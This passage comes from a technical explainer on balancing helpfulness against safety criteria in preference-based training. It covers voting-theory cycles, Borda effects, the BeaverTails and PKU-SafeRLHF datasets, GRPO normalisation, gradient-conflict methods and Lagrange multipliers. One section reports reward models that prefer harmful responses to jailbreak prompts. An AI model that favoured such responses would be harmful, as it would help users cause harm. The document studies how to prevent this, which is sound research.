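| Weapons | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

An annotator who chooses whichever response is better on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No reward can match all three choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The ranking on each criterion is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the annotator combines them.

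This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with criteria in place of voters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward can agree with every majority verdict if and only if the verdicts contain no such cycle.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model still produces a reward in this situation. If each label comes from a criterion picked at random, two thirds of the labels favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. The fitted model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair. Training on that reward leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, just as it would if the three responses were equally good on every criterion.

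Annotators who add up scores never produce a cycle, so how often cycles occur depends partly on how often annotators instead count the criteria each response wins. For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide voters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also show that if at least three voters draw their rankings independently from a certain random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

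That result is less of a concern for large groups of people. In the random model, the chance that a voter puts one response above another has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, so a large enough panel would settle on a consistent order unless some responses were equally popular. The cycles come from small panels, and a handful of safety criteria is a small panel however many annotators apply them. The model also assumes that the criteria are independent, which is doubtful because real safety criteria often overlap.

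Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which models the probability of each pairwise verdict and trains a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy would give A, B and C a third of the time each. The method can represent circular preferences, but it still learns from one verdict per pair, so a developer can't use it to find out which response is the private one.

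### What the fitted reward follows

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as the criterion behind the label or the annotator's identity. They show that a reward model fitted to labels that depend on hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins a comparison, taken over all the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can represent any function.

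The version in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) leaves out regularisation, which makes the reasoning short. Let p(a, b) be the share of labels that favour a over b. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over the other responses b.

The left side is the total of a's observed win rates, and the right side is the total the model predicts. The right side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher total must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry unknowingly repeated.

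To see what happens to a minority criterion, suppose annotators judge 80% of comparisons by helpfulness and 20% by privacy. Of three possible answers, the first is the most helpful but leaks private data, the second is fairly helpful and leaks nothing, and the third is a refusal. Annotators judging by privacy prefer either safe answer to the first and split evenly between the safe two.

| Response | Wins against the leaky answer | Wins against the careful answer | Wins against the refusal | Average |
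|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky answer | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Careful answer | 20% | – | 90% | 55% |
| Refusal | 20% | 10% | – | 15% |

The leaky answer gets the highest reward, and it would keep it until privacy decided 40% of the comparisons. The severity of the leak has no effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with an identity: the Borda count replaces each response's utility on a criterion with its percentile among the alternatives, then averages the percentiles. A response can't do worse than last, so a disastrous leak counts no more than a minor one if both come last on privacy. (The reward model does see the prompt, so what matters is the share of privacy judgements on similar prompts, not in the whole dataset.)

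The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. If we add six more refusals in different words, the leaky answer still averages 80%, but the careful answer beats each refusal 90% of the time, so its average rises to about 81%. It now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "clone effects" like this among the known defects of Borda-style rules. For the same reason, the ranking depends on how often developers sample each alternative. *Direct Alignment with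 Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO inherits this dependence and that more data doesn't remove it.

Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to each response independently. This condition describes tired annotators fairly well but a privacy criterion poorly, because privacy matters a great deal for the few responses that contain private data and hardly at all for the rest.

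Reward models that can't represent every function may do worse than a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction with six candidates in which the reward must be linear in a few features. The fitted reward ranks two of the candidates in the wrong order, even though all the voters agree on the right one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Hollender and Kraiczy's result that suitably reweighting the loss can prevent such errors and make the reward follow majority verdicts when these are consistent. Reweighting wouldn't help the privacy criterion here, because the leaky answer wins its comparisons by majorities of 80%.

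### Pooled labels and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

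| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The second row shows that the data contained the information needed to reject most of the harmful responses, but the pooled model still preferred a quarter of them. These tests measured reward models, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave somewhat differently.

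Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy for developers who did not record the criterion. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and training then uses the 1st percentile of those scores, which penalises responses on which the hidden criteria conflict. One version cut the rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. That is still well above 3.7%, and the model detects only that judgements conflict, not which criterion a response fails. They note that a developer who knows which criterion each label refers to could train separate models and combine them explicitly.

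### One preference matrix per criterion

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) keeps the comparisons on each criterion separate. For each criterion *j*, a matrix Pʲ records the probability Pʲ(*a*, *b*) that people judge *a* better than *b* on that criterion. When a policy π competes with a policy π′, its average win rates on the criteria form a vector P(π, π′).

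The developer then chooses a target set S of acceptable vectors. One example requires a win rate of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. The only restriction on S is that improving any entry of an acceptable vector must leave it acceptable.

Ideally, some policy would land in S whatever its opponent. Since this may be impossible, Bhatia and colleagues look for the policy whose worst result is closest to S:

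π* minimises, over all π, the maximum over π′ of the distance from P(π, π′) to S.

They call π* the Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games whose payoffs are vectors. They prove that if S is convex and the distance is one of the usual kinds, the quantity being minimised is convex and continuous in π. So if there are finitely many responses, a Blackwell winner always exists and standard convex optimisation can find it, though it may fall outside S.

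In the circle of preferences, suppose the developer wants a win rate of at least 50% on privacy, self-harm and weapons against every opponent, and measures distance from that target by the largest shortfall. The Blackwell winner gives A, B and C equally often. Against a policy that always answers A, it ties on privacy a third of the time and otherwise loses. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 1/6, which is 1/3 below the target. No other mixture does better. If the developer decides that only privacy needs to reach 50%, the Blackwell winner always answers A. The developer can change the target this way using the same labels, which would not have been possible if the labels had been pooled.

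Bhatia and colleagues also prove that target sets are more general than weights. Every weighted combination of the matrices corresponds to some target set, but for some target sets no weighting singles out the Blackwell winner.

The method has two drawbacks for language models. First, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the square of the number of responses, which makes it infeasible if every possible text counts as a response. Second, win rates are relative, so a response can win half its privacy comparisons while leaking data if the responses it is compared with leak just as much. Limiting the actual amount of leakage, or any other harm, requires more information, such as labels for individual responses.

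### A test with self-driving cars

To test their method on simulated driving, Bhatia and colleagues built five policies, A to E, and recorded them on an empty road, among traffic cones and among other cars. Fifty people recruited online compared all ten pairs of policies on five criteria: which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also said which car they would rather ride in.

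Policy C won on overall preference and under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried, including the participants' own ratings of how much each criterion mattered. Before collecting the data, the researchers had fixed two target sets, one that emphasised low collision risk and one that also traded it off against aggressiveness. These gave two Blackwell winners, R1 and R2, which switched between the five policies at random. R2 used E about 65% of the time and C about 31%.

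Another 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. R2 beat C, with 66% of participants preferring it (p = 0.03), but R1 lost to C, which 71% preferred. R2's win suggests that judging criteria separately can lead to a policy that people like better than any the overall verdicts would select. The evidence is modest, because a win by either mixture would have counted as support and the researchers did not adjust the test for this. Doubling the p-value, a common correction, gives about 0.06. R1's loss also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the target set, which the developer still has to choose.

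### Datasets with separate labels

Researchers at Peking University have released two large datasets that separate helpfulness from harmlessness, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels on question–answer pairs | 333,963 | 265,000 |
| Comparisons | 361,903 for each of helpfulness and harmlessness | 166,800, with separate and combined verdicts |
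| Severity | not graded | minor, moderate or severe |
| Harm categories | 14: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics, misinformation, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, child abuse | 19: national security, insults, discrimination, public health, copyright, violence, drugs, privacy, economic crime, mental manipulation, human trafficking, physical harm, sexual content, cybercrime, public order, environmental damage, psychological harm, white-collar crime, animal abuse |

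BeaverTails annotators first check each answer against the 14 harm categories and label it safe only if it passes all of them. They then rank the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, placing every safe answer above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine can therefore rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

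The harmlessness ranking is still a single verdict on 14 criteria. If one answer leaks an address and another encourages self-harm, the annotator has to decide which is worse, and the ranking records only that decision. The category labels are still available, so a developer can see which criterion an unsafe answer broke, but in BeaverTails they are yes-or-no labels that don't show how serious the violation was. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF provide some of this information. For example, a minor harm is one that people recover from without outside help, while a severe harm typically affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response.

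Adding more categories does not always add information, because categories can overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and Ji, Hong and colleagues report a trade-off between making categories fine and keeping them distinct. Annotators also disagree with each other. In BeaverTails, they agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

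BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both found that models did better when trained on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. BeaverTails also had annotators rank some answers on both criteria together, and trained a model on those combined rankings. GPT-4 preferred this model to the starting model in 65% of comparisons on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness, compared with 86% and 83% for a model trained on separate rankings. The gains from separate labels were smaller in PKU-SafeRLHF. Across three starting models, combined labels gave 81–84% on helpfulness and 86–89% on harmlessness, while separate labels gave 87–88% and 87–94%. In both experiments, the models with separate labels also used a different training algorithm, which adjusts the weight on the cost during training, so the gains can't be attributed to the labels alone.

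Ji, Liu and colleagues also replaced the harmlessness ranking with 14 classifiers, one per category, and used either their average or their highest probability as the cost. Both did worse than the ranking, with harmlessness scores of 59% for the average and 65% for the highest. They suggest that an answer flagged in several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than one flagged in a single category. Each version reduced the 14 probabilities to one cost, so the experiment doesn't show how well 14 separate limits would work.

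### Changing the prompts

Separate labels are of little use if no available response does well on every criterion. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of such responses to the prompts. A typical safety prompt contains only a harmful request, so the safe responses tend to be refusals. When the researchers sampled responses to such prompts, more than 30% got the lowest score for helpfulness. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 64 did not help. Models trained on the resulting data were harmless more than 99% of the time, but their win rate on helpfulness stayed at 53–54%.

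Their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts in four steps.

1. It finds prompts on which the model's responses score poorly on one criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. A language model merges each of these with a prompt of a complementary kind, producing several versions that call for both helpfulness and caution.
3. The model being trained answers each version many times. MORA keeps versions where some responses pass the other criteria and some fail.
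4. The preferred response is the one with the highest helpfulness score among those that pass, and the rejected response is the one with the lowest among those that fail. MORA picks the version with the widest gap between the two and trains on the pair with DPO.

In the main comparison on helpfulness and safety together, the starting model, a version of Llama 3, gave harmless responses to 46.7% of harmful requests and had a helpfulness win rate of 50%. MORA raised these to 96.5% and 79.1%. The best rival method by average score reached 94.0% and 70.1%, so most of MORA's advantage was in helpfulness. Huang, Lin and colleagues report a gain of 4.63 points in the average of the two scores, but their figures give about 5.8.

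A separate experiment combined a fixed set of safety data with up to 5,000 of the new examples. Harmlessness stayed above 97% once some were included, while the helpfulness win rate rose as high as 73%. This supports the idea that part of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness comes from the training data. It doesn't show that the prompts are the fundamental cause, because the evidence for a ceiling comes from sampling one model at most 64 times per prompt.

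The two scores also come from different tests, one of harmful requests and the other of ordinary instructions, so a model could do well on both and still fail on a request that mixes the two. MORA checks each criterion separately when it builds a pair, but DPO uses only the final label of which response is preferred. The rejected response has failed a safety check and is also unhelpful, and the label does not distinguish these two faults.

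## How normalisation and conflicting gradients distort a combined loss

A developer who scores each criterion separately and gives each a sensible weight may still not get the balance those weights describe. Many training algorithms rescale the rewards before using them, which changes how much each criterion counts. The criteria also all depend on the same model parameters, so a training step that improves the model on one criterion can make it worse on another.

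### Group-relative policy optimisation

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the updates of most training methods in a common form. Each update multiplies the gradient of log π(y | x) for each response by a coefficient, then averages the results over responses. A positive coefficient makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a coefficient of larger magnitude has a stronger effect. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient comes mainly from the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected.

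Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, does without that network and compares responses to the same prompt:

1. Sample a group of responses to the prompt.
2. Score each response on every criterion and add up the scores, with weights if the developer has set any. Call the total S.
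3. Subtract the group's mean total.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation.

The advantage of a response is therefore (S − mean) / (standard deviation). Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates at a similar size whether the rewards for a prompt are widely spread or close together, but it removes information about how large the differences between those rewards were.

### Adding the rewards before normalising

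*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The last row below adds a case where the two rewards, helpfulness and safety, disagree.

| Helpfulness and safety, response 1 | Helpfulness and safety, response 2 | Totals | Advantages if we add first | Advantages if we normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
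| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the normalised advantages are ±0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because the gap and the standard deviation both double. So when the other response scores 0, a response that is both helpful and safe gets no more credit than one that is only helpful.

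GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. In the group where one response passes both criteria, each reward contributes ±0.7071, for totals of ±1.4142. GDPO then divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards.

In the last row, response 2 gains as much safety as it loses helpfulness, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Normalising first doesn't help, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues claim that their method would preserve the difference in a similar case with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), but at equal weights those also cancel. Unequal weights would break the tie in favour of the criterion with more weight.

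A group of two responses is also an extreme case. In a larger group, GRPO's normalisation keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between the responses' totals and discards only the overall scale for that prompt. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much adding before normalising hurts in practice.

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and correct formatting of 80.7%, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The gains for the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. Normalising the two rewards separately also gave formatting more relative weight, because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the formatting reward from 0 to 1. This may account for some of the improvement.

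One alternative is to keep GRPO but skip the division by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. In the same experiment, this version scored 0% on the required format, so preserving more distinctions between rewards isn't enough to make training work.

Their mathematics experiments show that the weights may give little control. They rewarded models for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learnt to do it almost regardless of the weight. On AIME, a set of competition problems, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

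Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy reached 53.3% and the share of overlong answers reached 29.2%. The weights also had a more predictable effect after this change.

### Many reward vectors, one update

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the two-response result. They vary the rewards of one response and hold those of all the other responses in its group fixed.

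1. The total for that response is S = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ.
2. The group's mean and standard deviation depend on r₁, …, rₙ only through S.
3. The advantage is therefore a function of S alone, so all reward vectors with the same S produce the same advantage.

When rewards are summed with equal weights before normalisation, a response that scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on privacy gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.5 on both. GDPO normalises each reward by its own mean and standard deviation before summing, so the advantage becomes a sum of separate functions, w₁f₁(r₁) + … + wₙfₙ(rₙ), and two reward vectors with the same total usually produce different advantages.

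The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any method that maximised the weighted sum S. If S is what the developer wants, responses with equal S should be treated equally. Normalising each reward before summing also produces one number per response, so many reward vectors still share an advantage. The vectors that share one are different from those under the plain sum, and they depend on how the other responses in the group scored.

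The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. They compared the two orders of operation with equal weights on three benchmarks.

| Model | DCScore (accuracy and coverage) | CaptionQA (usefulness for answering questions) | CapArena (overall preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
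| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Rewards normalised first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Adding the objectives before normalising them left the model worse on all three than it was before training. The effect was much larger than in the tool-calling experiment, though results from image captioning may not apply well to safety training.

### When multipliers share a denominator

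Some constrained methods adjust their weights during training, raising the multiplier on a cost while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO interferes with this. The combined score is

S = λ_R·R − λ₁C₁ − … − λₙCₙ,

where R is the reward, the C's are costs and the λ's are their multipliers. GRPO divides this by σ_S, the standard deviation of S within the group, and σ_S depends on every multiplier. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of Cᵢ, the weight that training actually puts on the standardised cost is λᵢσᵢ/σ_S.

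Suppose that helpfulness, a privacy cost and a self-harm cost are uncorrelated, that each has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group, and that every multiplier is 1. Then σ_S is about 0.87, and each term has an actual weight of 0.58. If training raises the privacy multiplier to 3, σ_S rises to about 1.66. The actual weight on privacy rises to 0.90, while the weights on helpfulness and self-harm fall to 0.30, even though their multipliers are still 1.

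The three terms are still in the ratio 3:1:1 within this group, because they share a denominator. The balance changes when training averages over prompts. On a prompt where no response leaks private data, the privacy cost doesn't vary, and self-harm has a weight of 0.71 whatever the privacy multiplier is. The same self-harm multiplier counts more than twice as much on that prompt as on the first one. If one cost is the only term that varies within a group, its multiplier cancels, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 100.

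Girgis and colleagues solve this by standardising the reward and each cost separately, then combining them with the multipliers. Tripling the privacy multiplier then triples the privacy term and leaves the others alone. (In their own implementation the multipliers must add up to one, so raising one still lowers the rest.)

The remedy changes what a multiplier means, and the researchers who proposed it acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. A multiplier now sets the penalty per standard deviation of cost, not per unit of cost. If one response in 16 leaks private data, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and if half do, it is 0.5, so the same multiplier penalises each leak about twice as heavily when leaks are rare. A developer who had calculated the right penalty per leak in advance could not use it directly as the multiplier in either version. Adjusting the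 multipliers during training can partly compensate.

They tested the two versions in three settings. In the simplest, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal, with limits of 1% each on the rates at which it steps on lava and runs its battery low. Combining before standardising drove both rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers stayed small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards their limits and gave more consistent results over five runs. Staying far below a limit isn't dangerous, but it shows that something other than the limit determined the agent's behaviour.

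The largest test used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, and a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes from images. The limits required 99% compliance with each of three rules. In the table, the fixed weight on staying in the drivable area is 0.8 because the starting model was worst at that.

| Training, real driving scenes | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score |
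|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| Fixed weights, combined first | 88.7% | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.463 |
| Fixed weights, standardised first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| Adjusted multipliers, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| Adjusted multipliers, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, training made the model worse at the rule that had 80% of the weight. Standardising first made the decline smaller, and adjusting the multipliers turned it into an improvement. Even the best version missed all three limits, though it missed the direction limit only narrowly. On harder synthetic scenes, its compliance fell to between 83% and 90%. A constrained version of PPO, which keeps the second network, scored slightly higher on those scenes (0.536 against 0.516) but lower on the real ones.

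On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the aim was to shorten answers subject to limits on correctness, formatting and whole-number answers. Standardising each signal before combining them raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 75.1% to 80.2% for one with 3 billion, and from 73.1% to 88.7% for one with 7 billion. The largest model's answers also became about twice as long. As in the gridworld, the multipliers had more of their intended effect when each signal was standardised separately, which here meant giving up some brevity for correctness.

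### When gradients conflict

A developer using DPO with separate comparisons for each criterion still has several losses to reduce at once, even though DPO doesn't sample groups of responses or divide by a standard deviation. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and a small step in the opposite direction reduces the loss.

Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict if their inner product g₁ · g₂ is negative. A step of size η against g₁ changes the second loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂), so the second loss increases when the gradients conflict. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the helpfulness loss has gradient (4, 1), and the safety loss has gradient (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. Adding them with equal weight gives (3, 2). A step of size η against that vector reduces the helpfulness loss by about 14η but increases the safety loss by about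 η, because the helpfulness gradient is larger.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), due to the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri, chooses new weights at every step. It solves

minimise ‖c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ‖ over weights c₁, …, cₙ that are at least zero and add up to one.

In the example, the shortest such vector is (0, 1), with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety. A step against it reduces both losses by η. In general, if the shortest vector isn't zero, its inner product with every gradient is positive, so a small enough step against it reduces every loss. Among all steps of the same length, this one also maximises the smallest improvement in any loss.

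The shortest vector that MGDA finds tends to lie close to the shortest gradient. A loss that is nearly at its minimum has a small gradient, so it gets most of the weight, and progress on the other losses can almost stop. One fix is to scale every gradient to length one before choosing the weights, but this gives a loss near its minimum the same priority as one that has barely improved.

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) instead divides each gradient by the current value of its loss. It uses the scaled gradients to choose the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. Criteria whose gradients are small relative to their remaining loss get more weight, since these are probably furthest from being solved. On a toy problem with two losses that share a minimum, the method reached that minimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients and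 1,201 for equal weights. The original MGDA stalled.

However, MGDA's guarantee no longer holds when the method chooses weights for one set of vectors and applies them to another. In the example above, suppose the helpfulness loss is 0.6 and the safety loss is 0.2. The method then gives them weights of about 0.51 and 0.49, and the step increases the safety loss. The problem disappears when the losses are equal, as they are at the start of DPO training, and grows as they become less equal.

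### Results on language models

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four rated responses each. The criteria were helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best response in the dataset, and the net win rate was wins minus losses.

For Gemma-2-2b-it (2.6 billion parameters), MGDA-Decoupled improved the overall net win rate by 2.3 percentage points and was the only method with a statistically significant gain over the starting model. Its lead over equal weights on the individual criteria was just 0.3 to 0.7 points. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it gained 4.7 points overall, compared with 4.1 for unit-length gradients, and every method did significantly better than the starting model.

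These margins are small, and the data contained little conflict for the method to resolve, because honesty and truthfulness often go together and there was no harmlessness criterion. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the advantage would be larger for criteria that oppose each other, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, tested that pair with a different method, RACO. It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent, which starts from the developer's weighted average of the gradients, g₀. The algorithm picks the vector within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from g₀, where c is less than one, that makes the smallest improvement in any loss as large as possible. In the example, equal weights give g₀ = (1.5, 1). With c = 0.4, the algorithm changes this to about (0.99, 1.51), and a step against the new vector reduces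 both losses.

Chen and colleagues found that the correction sometimes favoured criteria with low weights too strongly. RACO therefore caps each criterion's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. The cap protects whatever priorities the developer set, so if safety has a weight of 0.2 and helpfulness 0.8, it limits corrections that favour safety.

The first test of RACO used summaries of Reddit posts, judged on quality and brevity. In 60% of the 92,858 comparisons, the higher-quality summary was longer, so the two criteria conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries, but only RACO also improved their brevity.

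The safety experiments with RACO used BeaverTails and four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each with about 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of two rival methods, one of which used the weighted sum of gradients. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons for every model and rival. With 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, it won between 43% and 79%.

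Chen and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that, at high harmlessness weights, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness. That may be a good trade in general, but a developer whose safety limit falls between the two methods' harmlessness scores would have to reject it.

### Pareto stationarity and safety limits

MGDA stops when its shortest vector is zero. At that point, to a first approximation, no small change to the parameters reduces every loss at once, and the model is called Pareto-stationary. This is weaker than Pareto-optimality, because a larger change might still reduce every loss. Training estimates the gradients from small batches, so even this guarantee is approximate.

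Chen and colleagues prove a more specific guarantee for RACO. For smooth losses and small enough steps, any point it converges to is Pareto-stationary and is also a stationary point of the plain weighted loss. If the weighted loss has only one stationary point, RACO can only end where ordinary training on the weighted sum would, so any benefit must come from getting there faster or more smoothly. If there are several, as is likely for a neural network, RACO may end at a better one. In both cases, the outcome still depends on the developer's weights.

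Neither guarantee ensures that a policy stays within the limits. In the earlier four-response example, the policy trained without limits breaks both of them but is still Pareto-stationary, because the gradient of its helpfulness objective is zero and MGDA can put all the weight on that objective. If MGDA started from this policy, it would leave the policy unchanged.

A better starting point doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a model leaks private data in 25% of its answers and MGDA reduces this to 20%, at which point any further reduction would make the model less helpful. Training stops because no step improves both, and MGDA is designed to avoid improving one at the other's expense. To enforce a 10% limit, training has to compare the leak rate with 10% and keep reducing it until it meets the limit, even though the model becomes less helpful.

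## Turning limits on averages into one reward with Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on one cost. With the right weights, a model that maximises helpfulness minus the weighted costs stays within every limit, even though the limits no longer appear in its reward. For limits on averages, the KL penalty leads to a formula developers can use to calculate these weights, in some methods before training begins.

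### Deriving the prices

Give each limit a multiplier λᵢ of at least zero. Then subtract from the objective λᵢ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ₁(E[c₁(x, y)] − d₁) − … − λₙ(E[cₙ(x, y)] − dₙ).

Four steps lead from here to the prices.

1. Hold the multipliers fixed and find the best policy. The limits dᵢ add only a constant, so this is the ordinary KL-penalised problem with the reward r_λ = r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₙcₙ. Its solution is π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_λ(x, y)/β) / Z_λ(x), where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
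2. Put π_λ back into the Lagrangian. The KL-penalised part equals β log Z_λ(x) at each prompt, so the total is g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λ₁d₁ + … + λₙdₙ, with the expectation taken over prompts. This is the dual function. It has only n unknowns, however many responses there are.
3. Differentiate g with respect to λᵢ. The slope is dᵢ − E[cᵢ], the limit minus the expected cost under π_λ.
4. Differentiate again, with respect to λⱼ. The result is the covariance of cᵢ and cⱼ among π_λ's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

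If the policy π_λ exceeds limit i, the slope of g with respect to λᵢ is negative, so raising λᵢ lowers g. A covariance matrix never gives negative curvature, so g is convex and every local minimum is global.

The multipliers that minimise g, written λ*, give a policy π_λ* that meets every limit, and no other policy within the limits has a higher objective. At the minimum, each multiplier is either positive, where g has zero slope and the cost equals its limit, or zero, where the slope is at least zero and the cost is at or below its limit. The terms that the Lagrangian subtracts are therefore all zero for π_λ*, so its objective equals its Lagrangian. For any other policy within the limits, those terms are zero or negative, so its objective is no higher than its Lagrangian, which is no higher than the Lagrangian of π_λ*.

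Huang and colleagues derive these results for any number of safety properties, with some signs reversed because their safety scores must exceed a margin.

### When the derivation holds

The argument depends on g having a minimum. If the developer in the four-response example set both limits at zero, g would keep falling as the multipliers grew, so no finite multipliers would minimise it. Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

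A neural network may only approximate π_λ*, so its average costs may exceed the limits. Without the KL penalty, several policies can maximise the combined reward at the same multipliers, and some of them may violate the limits.

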